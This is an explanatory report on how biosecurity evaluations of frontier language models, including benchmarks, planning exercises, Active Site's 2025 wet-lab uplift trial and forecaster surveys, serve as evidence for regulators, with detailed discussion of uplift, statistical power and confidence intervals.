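# Biosecurity evaluations of frontier language models as evidence for regulators

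## What misuse-risk evidence is and who uses it

A biosecurity evaluation of a frontier language model tests how much the model could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests, and the results inform decisions about whether a model goes on sale, which requests it refuses and who may use it.

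Regulators who have to judge those decisions have no publicly documented case of an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to make. In October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5 (Britain's domestic security service), called AI's effect on bioweapons "not yet realised", but said it was the misuse of AI he would give the most weight, as LBC reported in *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. The closest public case is an alleged plot that police in India investigated in 2025, in which a doctor and others had consulted chatbots about a toxin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. There is also no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security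 News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

Regulators also have to rely on indirect measurements of whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can test this from end to end, because the test would end with a person building a weapon, as Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the US think tank RAND, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Even making the components to prove that a model helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

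The absence of attacks is weak evidence of low risk. The models that worry evaluators most came out in 2025 and 2026, and a kind of attack that happens once in several decades would probably not show up in so short a record. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the continuing disagreement among informed people to the lack of a longer record.

### Why biology became the main test case

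Biological attacks are rare. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on a 2015 review that listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone, and five people died. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, while *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* counts 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020. The datasets presumably use different criteria, since many recorded incidents are hoaxes or threats. Even the largest count comes to about four events a year, which is very little data for estimating how often a serious attack would succeed.

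Biological attacks are rare even though many people are trained in biology. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, and almost none of them has wanted to carry out such an attack. The people who do want to carry one out have rarely had the skill. Much of the worry about AI is that it could give them that skill. Scepticism about this often rests on the view that the skill comes from hands-on experience and can't be learned from a chatbot.

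The possible harm is enormous. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra notes that COVID-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths and that the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in under two years. Those outbreaks were natural and don't indicate how likely an engineered one is, but their death tolls show why a regulator cannot dismiss even a small probability of one.

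Biological knowledge is also dual-use, meaning that it can serve both medicine and weapons. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told The Irish Times that information for creating a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A developer could remove most of the risk by having its model refuse all virology questions, but the model would then be of little use to vaccine researchers. Because restrictions can hinder useful research, a regulator needs to know how much they reduce risk. Cyber security has the same tension but much better data, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and observe the results.

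### Uplift, marginal risk and residual risk

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance at a task when they have a tool (here, an AI model), compared with their performance without it. For example, if a bicycle thief can open three locks in ten with bolt cutters and six in ten with an angle grinder, the uplift from the grinder is three more locks in ten.

Marginal risk is the risk that a tool adds to what people could already do. Suppose thieves stole 100 bicycles a year before a shop began renting out a tool they could use, and 130 a year afterwards. The marginal risk is the extra 30 thefts a year. Residual risk is the part of that added risk that remains despite precautions. If the shop then demands identity documents and thefts fall to 110 a year, the residual risk is the remaining ten extra thefts. For a language model, the precautions are its safeguards: refusals, filters on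 inputs and outputs, and checks on users.

People often confuse uplift with marginal risk. Uplift is how much a model helps one person with one task. Marginal risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does, so a model that doubles a person's chance of success adds almost no risk if hardly anyone tries. A model could provide novice uplift, which helps people with little biological training, without providing expert uplift, which helps people who already have that training, or the reverse.

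The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to add risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework compares its models' help with the tools available in 2021. A new model's marginal risk is smaller when the baseline is today's internet, including free chatbots. If every company uses that baseline, each release looks harmless beside the last one. The meaning of "uplift" also varies between documents. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on real cases, it means how much more harm an actor did with AI than without, which is closer to marginal risk as defined above.

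### Five kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which models are scored. The non-profit SecureBio developed the best-known one in this field, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times reported in 2026 that some three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. A regulator can learn from such a score whether a model has the written knowledge to solve a certain kind of problem, and whether it has more of that knowledge than last year's model. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone with the questions can repeat them, but they don't measure whether a person could put the model's answers to use.

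In red-team planning exercises, people play the attacker in order to find weaknesses. Participants draft a plan for an attack on paper, some with a model and some without, and specialists judge how workable the plans are. Mouton and colleagues at RAND ran such an exercise in 2024 with an internet-only comparison group and found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans, as Anterola and colleagues recount. These exercises can test whether a model improves planning, but the viability of the plans remains the judges' opinion because nobody carries them out.

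In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to carry out tasks with or without a model, then compare the results. Those without it, the control group, can usually use ordinary internet search. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the model, so these trials give the best evidence on cause and effect. In the largest trial in a wet lab (a laboratory for physical biological work), the non-profit Active Site found no significant uplift among 153 people with minimal experience in biology. A regulator can learn from a trial how much one generation of models helped one group of people with one set of harmless stand-in tasks. Trials are also slow. According to Hindustan Times, four new frontier models came out in the six months Active Site took to publish.

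None of this evidence measures the amount of harm, so analysts estimate it with quantitative risk models. The simplest multiply the number of attempted attacks per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm caused by a successful attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this approach to estimate the expected annual economic loss from cyberattacks, with experts translating benchmark scores into changes in the model's factors. Anterola and colleagues applied the same structure to biology but declined to produce a figure, because nobody has observed values for any of the three factors. Analysts can still use such a model to calculate how much harm would follow from a set of assumptions and which assumption most affects the result. This helps researchers see where a new measurement would change the answer. Such models are also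 easy to abuse, because readers can mistake a monetary estimate for a finding even when every input was a guess.

Only reports of real misuse provide evidence about what people do outside a test. Anthropic published five biological cases in September 2026, and believes that no private company had done so before. The cases involved working scientists whose projects could have supported weapons development, though the company does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, cautioned that nobody can determine from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes him and also describes a separate 30-day sweep of accounts that Anthropic linked to "adversarial state institutions", which found roughly 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary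 civilian science.

Such reports can show that people with real laboratories want help that a developer restricts, and that some of them will make an effort to get it. They don't show how common this is, because a company can report only what it detects. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make their requests look benign, so the cases that are easiest to recognise may be the least dangerous.

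### Four statistical terms

In a hypothetical uplift trial with 50 people in each group, ten succeed with the model and five without it. The risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, is 20% over 10%, or 2. The headline would be that the model doubles the success rate.

With so few successes, luck could account for much of that. A confidence interval shows how much by giving the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, which they calculate by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. In the imaginary trial it runs from roughly 0.7 to 5.4, so the result is compatible with a model that reduces people's success and with one that multiplies it by five. Because the range includes 1, the value for no effect, researchers would call the difference "not statistically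 significant".

A ratio reported without a confidence interval can mislead. Anthropic's trials with experts gave ratios of 1.82 for one model and 1.97 for a later one, against a warning threshold of 2. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the company reported no intervals, so the increase may be noise.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the model in the example truly raises success from 10% to 20%. A trial with 50 people in each group would find a significant difference only about three times in ten. To reach 80% power, the usual target, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a small trial may therefore mean only that the trial was too small to detect it.

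A primary endpoint is the one outcome, chosen in advance, on which a trial's main conclusion rests. Researchers can record dozens of outcomes, such as tasks finished, hours spent and errors made. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Naming the endpoint beforehand stops researchers from picking the best result afterward or, in a company's case, the one that looks safest.

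### Which decisions use the evidence, and who takes them

Developers make the first decisions and also the most. They decide whether to release a model, how strong its safeguards should be and whether to give some users access to more of its abilities than others. Most large developers tie these decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said in advance they will act.

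In practice, developers have often tightened safeguards when they could not show that a model was safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic gives a similar account of its later decisions about expert users. It says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Because the evidence on current models is "no longer certain", it launched Claude Fable 5 with tighter limits on dual-use biology.

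Restricting access to a model is a middle course between releasing it to everyone and withholding it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run trusted-access programmes, which vet users before giving them access to advanced abilities. The limits on other users can be blunt. For example, The Irish Times reported in 2026 that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers most of the biology and chemistry requests that people send to Fable.

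Public bodies have powers over AI companies, chiefly to require reports and impose fines. In Europe these powers belong to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In the United States the strongest duties come from state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the states' attorneys general enforce. A fine requires stronger evidence than a safeguard does, because a regulator may have to defend the measurement in court, while a company can add a filter on a suspicion and remove it a month later.

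The US federal government can test models but had no general rule requiring such tests when Anthropic's cases came out. Guerra says in the RAND interview that she helped build the National Institute of Standards and Technology's capacity to evaluate models for national-security weaknesses. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in September 2026 that no US government policy required developers to have frontier models assessed for biological risk. Gounder also stresses this gap.

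Similarly, Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models from the major developers and publishes findings that companies and other governments use, but it cannot block a release or fine anyone. MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre, which McCallum announced in his October speech, will work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre to assess the risks of developing AI.

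## How an uplift trial works and what the largest one found

Active Site ran the largest wet-lab uplift trial so far in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial tested whether people with almost no laboratory experience get further in physical biological work with help from language models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the design and results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* in enough detail for outsiders to check most of it, and they also published the analysis code. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

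### How the trial ran

Active Site recruited adults in the Boston area through universities, social media and community events, and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. So "novice" here means something like a bright student who has hardly worked in a laboratory. A sample of the general public would probably have done worse.

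Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they would be in. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to a group with access to models and 76 to the control group, using a public source of random numbers that the team could not manipulate. Random assignment evens out differences between the groups on average, but chance still leaves some, which the confidence interval allows for. For example, twelve people in the model group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control group.

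The control group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked AI tools, messaging and email on their devices. The other group had the same resources plus the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without one of their main safeguards, the safety classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured the uplift that developers need to know when deciding how strong their safeguards must be. A member of the public using the same models that summer might have got less help.

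Participants came for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, and the rules forbade them to study the tasks at home. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production, which used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The trial also included a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring genetic material. Participants got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked.

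The scorers did not know which participants had used a model. Participants handed in samples under code names to two coordinators who had no part in the scoring, and the team mixed the samples from both groups before assessing them. This stops a scorer who expects the models to help from marking the model group's borderline work too generously. Active Site could not hide group assignments from participants, so some of the control group may have tried less hard out of disappointment, or harder out of pride.

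Before the laboratory work began, the team publicly registered its primary endpoint, which was the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks. It registered the detailed statistical plan after the work had started but before the analysts learned who was in which group. Once the sessions were over, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because the materials it had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. The team made both changes before the analysts had seen the results by group. Similar changes made afterwards would be a serious problem, so anyone who reads a developer's own trial should check when its changes were made.

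Twenty-five people dropped out or attended too few sessions, 12 from the control group and 13 from the model group. The main analysis counts them as failures. People may give up because their tools aren't helping, so comparing only those who stayed would no longer compare two randomly assigned groups. Four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI tools during the study, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

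The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, provided part of the funding, and staff at several of those companies advised on the design. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The endpoint was public from the start and the scorers were blinded, which is stronger reassurance because it would have left a sponsor few ways to influence the result.

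### The results

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). Taken at face value, the risk ratio of 0.79 means the models made success slightly less likely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site points out in its summary that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to about 1.18.

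The table adds the results for each task, which were secondary outcomes.

| Outcome | With models | Control group | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Liquid handling (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
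| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1. Cell culture came closest to a significant difference. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would appear about 6% of the time, and the team had set its limit at 5%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and passed the 5% test. This result deserves less weight because the comparison leaves out the people who gave up, and because the team tested several outcomes without adjusting for the added chance of a false positive.

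Still, cell culture is the trial's most convincing evidence that the models helped. Participants with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the control group. Based on the success rates above, participants with access to the best models of mid-2025 had about 1.8 times the control group's odds of success at the task. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test was associated with a similar increase, to about 1.9 times the odds.

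Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pools all five tasks. It uses a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about how large an effect could be and updates them with the data. The Bayesian model also estimates each participant's skill and uses results from the other tasks to inform the estimate for each task. For a typical task of this kind, including untested ones, it gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold.) The estimated probability that the language models help at all is 85.5%.

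The 1.42 estimate shouldn't be treated as the trial's finding, because the team chose this analysis after it knew how few people had succeeded. The estimate also covers only one task, while the danger that regulators worry about requires someone to complete all of them. For the whole core sequence, the same statistical model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate is above 1, although the raw ratio is below it, because the statistical model also uses results from tasks where the group with language models did better. This is reasonable if skill at one task helps predict skill at the others, and several alternative versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled results.

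The team also split the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The share of people who reached a step was higher in the model group than in the control group for 21 of the 22 steps (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17). This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task also misses every later step in it. A second Bayesian analysis accounts for this by using the furthest step each person reached. It estimates the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

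So the models probably helped more people get started and make somewhat more progress. Whether that matters depends on what would have happened after week eight, which the trial was too short to show. The people who were ahead at the deadline might have finished sooner, in which case a longer trial would have found a difference in completion, or they might have got stuck at the same hard step as everyone else.

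### What a trial of this size can detect

Active Site expected the tasks to be much easier than they were. Its pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, so the trial lost most of that power.

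A short calculation shows how much. It is fresh arithmetic on the trial's numbers and does not come from the paper. It uses the normal approximation, a standard shortcut for comparing two percentages, with a one-sided 5% test (one that looks only for improvement, as the trial's did) and 80% power. If p₁ is the success rate without a model and p₂ the rate with one, the number of people needed in each group is

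n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two numbers in the first bracket stand for the 5% test and the 80% power. The square bracket measures the chance variation in the two success rates, and the last term is the difference between those rates, squared. Because of the squaring, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 250.

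| True success rate with models | Rise from 6.6% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% | Threefold | 77 |
| 13.2% | Twofold | About 250 |
| 9.2% | 1.4-fold | About 1,300 |

Active Site's trial had enough participants to detect a tripling of the success rate, but not a much smaller effect. The test it used is stricter than this approximation when successes are rare, so these figures slightly overstate the trial's ability to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues reached a similar result after the trial, calculating about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

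The trial had little statistical power mainly because so few participants succeeded. If 55% of the control group succeed, as they did at cell culture, a trial needs only about 54 people in each group to detect a 1.4-fold rise. Designers of uplift trials therefore have to choose between easy tasks, which give clear statistics about something that hardly matters for security, and tasks that resemble the real danger but are so hard that almost nobody completes them.

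The finding of "no significant difference" is strong evidence against a very large effect. Four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true success rate between 2% and 13%, so these models are unlikely to enable a quarter of such novices to complete the core tasks. The difference between the groups could plausibly be anything from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the control group to 6.9 points in favour of the group using the models.

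The trial is only weak evidence against a moderate effect. If the models really did double the success rate, a trial this size would miss the effect more often than not. It is therefore wrong to cite the trial as proof that models don't help novices, or to cite the results on four of the five tasks as proof that they do. A dramatic effect is unlikely for these people and these models, but a doubling remains possible.

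The success rates of 5% and 7% are not estimates of how many novices could make a virus on their own. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the core tasks as separate exercises that they did not have to join together. Other conditions, such as the deadline and the ban on asking anyone for advice, made the tasks harder than in real life. It is unclear whether these differences raise or lower the risk ratio overall, since models might help either more or less with planning and organising than with bench work.

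### Why the models did not help more

The result contrasts with findings from tests on written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on such problems as novices with only the internet. The usual explanation for such a gap is tacit knowledge, which people gain only through hands-on practice.

Some of the participants' impressions fit that explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because videos show the hand movements. People with models thought less of them in week eight than in week two, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped. But the results fit the explanation badly. Cell culture depends heavily on touch and judgement by eye, yet more than half of the control group managed it without a model or a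 teacher. Molecular cloning begins with a lot of desk work, which ought to suit a language model, but it was the only task where the model group did worse than the control group.

The models' advice was often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants with access to models asked for their first cloning materials sooner than the control group, but they didn't ask for the right ones any sooner. Novices often can't catch errors that an expert might have caught.

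In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tried to measure the size of this problem by reviewing the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 people in that group who had asked for cloning materials, only 29 ended up with a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The original data had suggested that most people failed at the bench, because 56 of the 60 had asked for the right materials and only 12 went on to succeed. According to the notebooks, however, many had asked for several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones.

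If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage was about 41%, compared with the 21% or so that the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues rightly treat 41% as an upper figure, because the people who chose the right approach may also have been more capable. Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can fix bad advice in the next model, while a lack of manual skill would protect us for longer. Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find more uplift, because they found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in 2025 and cope better with badly worded questions.

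The participants' skill at using models is another limit. They averaged 23 prompts a day, but some barely used the models at all, and 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work, which is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Four hours of training may not have been enough. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against more use bringing more benefit. That seems too strong. They estimate that people whose use was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a large benefit as well as with none. Heavy users may also have been those struggling most.

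Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. It measured what ordinary novices got out of general chatbots in one summer. A determined person could spend months learning to get good answers, or use software built on the models to make them easier to work with.

### What forecasters had expected

During the trial, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, to collect predictions of the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey covered 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

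The median forecaster expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. If the forecasters had been right, a trial of this size would have had roughly 77% power to detect the difference (by the same approximation as above), so the trial was a fair test of their forecast, and the results count against it.

Virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the work best. Their median predictions were that 30% of novices would succeed with the internet but no models, and 40% with models. The superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. These groups are small, so the differences between them could be noise. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. They mostly overestimated the success rate without models, since their two medians imply that models would raise success by only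 a third. The superforecasters came closer on both success rates but expected models to double success.

The trial therefore corrected two separate beliefs, one about what novices can do unaided and one about how much models help them. Before it, people could disagree about the risk from AI without noticing that they really disagreed about what novices can do unaided. Because the trial measured the success rate without models, a later trial that finds a 20% success rate with them will be much easier to interpret, at least for tasks like these.

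The results changed forecasters' estimates of the wider danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. A small shift is reasonable, because the trial could rule out a large effect but little else. The forecasters' first estimates also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and one trial of novices could not settle most of the disagreements behind it.

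Parry and colleagues also asked people to suppose that a repeat with newer models found that 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate of outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%. By the calculation above, a trial as large as Active Site's would very probably detect a gap that wide, which is the kind of result that would alarm people most.

### Cost, time and the next trial

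The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to an article by one of its senior authors for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. He compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. He thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them well. Four people worked full time on this one for over a year, designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants.

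Cost would be more of an obstacle to a trial that could detect smaller effects. At the same average cost per participant, a trial with 500 people would cost about $6 million and one with 2,600 people about $32 million. The true figures would be lower because much of the spending is on setup, which need not grow with the number of participants. A trial large enough to detect a doubling looks affordable for a government or a group of AI companies. Looking for a better endpoint would probably be wiser than recruiting thousands of novices to detect a 1.4-fold rise.

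Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an uplift trial. The METR article therefore proposes running trials regularly, alongside the quicker tests that companies run on each model. According to the article, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants received two of them: GPT-5 on 7 August, 15 days before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before it ended.

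The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial with 2026 models as of early December 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for its randomised evidence on novices in the laboratory, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues described trials with newer models as yet to come. The forecasters had seen the 2025 result and did not expect a repeat to differ much. Their median prediction for the model group was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. They made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures began with bad advice.

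## Benchmarks, planning exercises and expert trials

Laboratory trials are too slow for most release decisions, so developers' published evidence about biology comes mainly from faster tests. These range from question sets that a model can answer in minutes to exercises in which people spend hours writing a plan with a model's help. Some have found much larger effects than Active Site's laboratory trial did, and others have found none.

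### How people and models score on the Virology Capabilities Test

Each question in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test describes a problem with an experiment and lists statements about it, and the person or model must select every true statement and none of the false ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which used 60 of the questions, such lists had four to ten statements. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a list of four right and a 1 in 1,024 chance with a list of ten. Virologists averaged 22% on this test, which reflects far more knowledge than the same score would on an ordinary exam with four options, where guessing scores 25%.

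The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except language models and colleagues. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), and the latest models score more than twice the virologists' average.

Novices with no training in biology got 5.1% of the questions right with only the internet and 27.7% with the models of mid-2025, compared with 22% for virologists. But the novices had up to an hour and a half per question, at least three times as long as the virologists. At work, virologists can also spend a week on a problem or ask a colleague, so the 22% probably understates what experts can do.

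### Novices on written problems

The novice scores come from a wider study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The researchers gave 57 novices eight sets of tasks, including multiple-choice questions, programming and a virology planning exercise that could take 13 hours. Some participants could consult several frontier models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The control group could use the internet, but with the AI summaries in Google's search results switched off.

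Accuracy was about 5% among controls and a little over 17% among novices with models, about three and a half times as high. The reported figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) seems to be an odds ratio, which is how the team labels the interval. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They rose roughly fourfold, from about 1 to 19 to about 1 to 5, so the effect is large on either measure.

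The study rests on fewer people than the total suggests. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the questions in six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without models, so the team could compare each person's results under both conditions. This is a sensible way to handle differences in ability, but results from ten people are weak evidence for claims about novices in general, and some participants already had experience testing language models.

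Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets for which the team had expert scores. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology techniques, experts scored 33% and novices with models scored 25%.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, about twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the models scored 61% and the novices 42%. So the novices were discarding some of the models' correct answers. Most novices (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

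A trial with novices can therefore understate how much help a model could give. Uplift might grow without any new model as people learn when to trust the existing ones. The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

Using models also increased people's confidence, which was too high for their accuracy. When participants with models said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45%, compared with about 35% for equally sure participants in the control group. In a laboratory, such overconfidence could waste weeks.

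The long virology exercise was the only set of tasks where models didn't help. The control group scored 58% and the model group 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The team had given everyone the scientific paper the exercise depended on, and suspects this removed most of the advantage of having a model. The result is slightly less reliable because the team accidentally left a required part out of the participants' instructions and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for one stage.

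The study's conclusion that safeguards hardly hindered misuse needs more caution. The team bases it on a reported 89.6% of participants with models who gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. But it reached that figure by using language models and keyword searches to look for complaints in what participants wrote, and someone may run into a refusal without writing about it. The labels also look noisy, since they record refusals by a model for 22% of the control participants, who were supposed to be working without one.

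### Planning exercises

RAND's 2024 exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without language models, but it involved only 15 teams and used models from summer 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. With so few teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect.

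OpenAI ran a larger study in the same period with 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and some also had GPT-4. Judges scored their written answers on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes this as "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

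The differences were not significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The study had five measures, five stages of an attack and two groups of people, which makes 50 possible comparisons. If a team applies the usual Bonferroni correction to all 50, each result must meet a 0.1% significance threshold instead of 5%. This reduces the risk of reporting a danger that isn't there. It also makes real effects easier to miss, which is usually the worse mistake in a safety test.

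Amazon's much bigger study, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon with 527 participants, 139 of them on biology. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. One group of 45 planned an attack on paper using only the internet, and a group of 49 planned with a model that Amazon had not yet released. A third group of 45 planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on another day.

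Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant after correction, and both conditions held for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. No biology score met all these conditions, and biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

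Gupta and colleagues deserve credit for fixing the rule in advance, but it is so demanding that a model that greatly helped people write new plans without helping them revise old ones would pass as safe. Also, nobody revised a plan without the model, so the revision comparison can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second session. This would tend to exaggerate uplift, which makes the negative result for biology somewhat more convincing.

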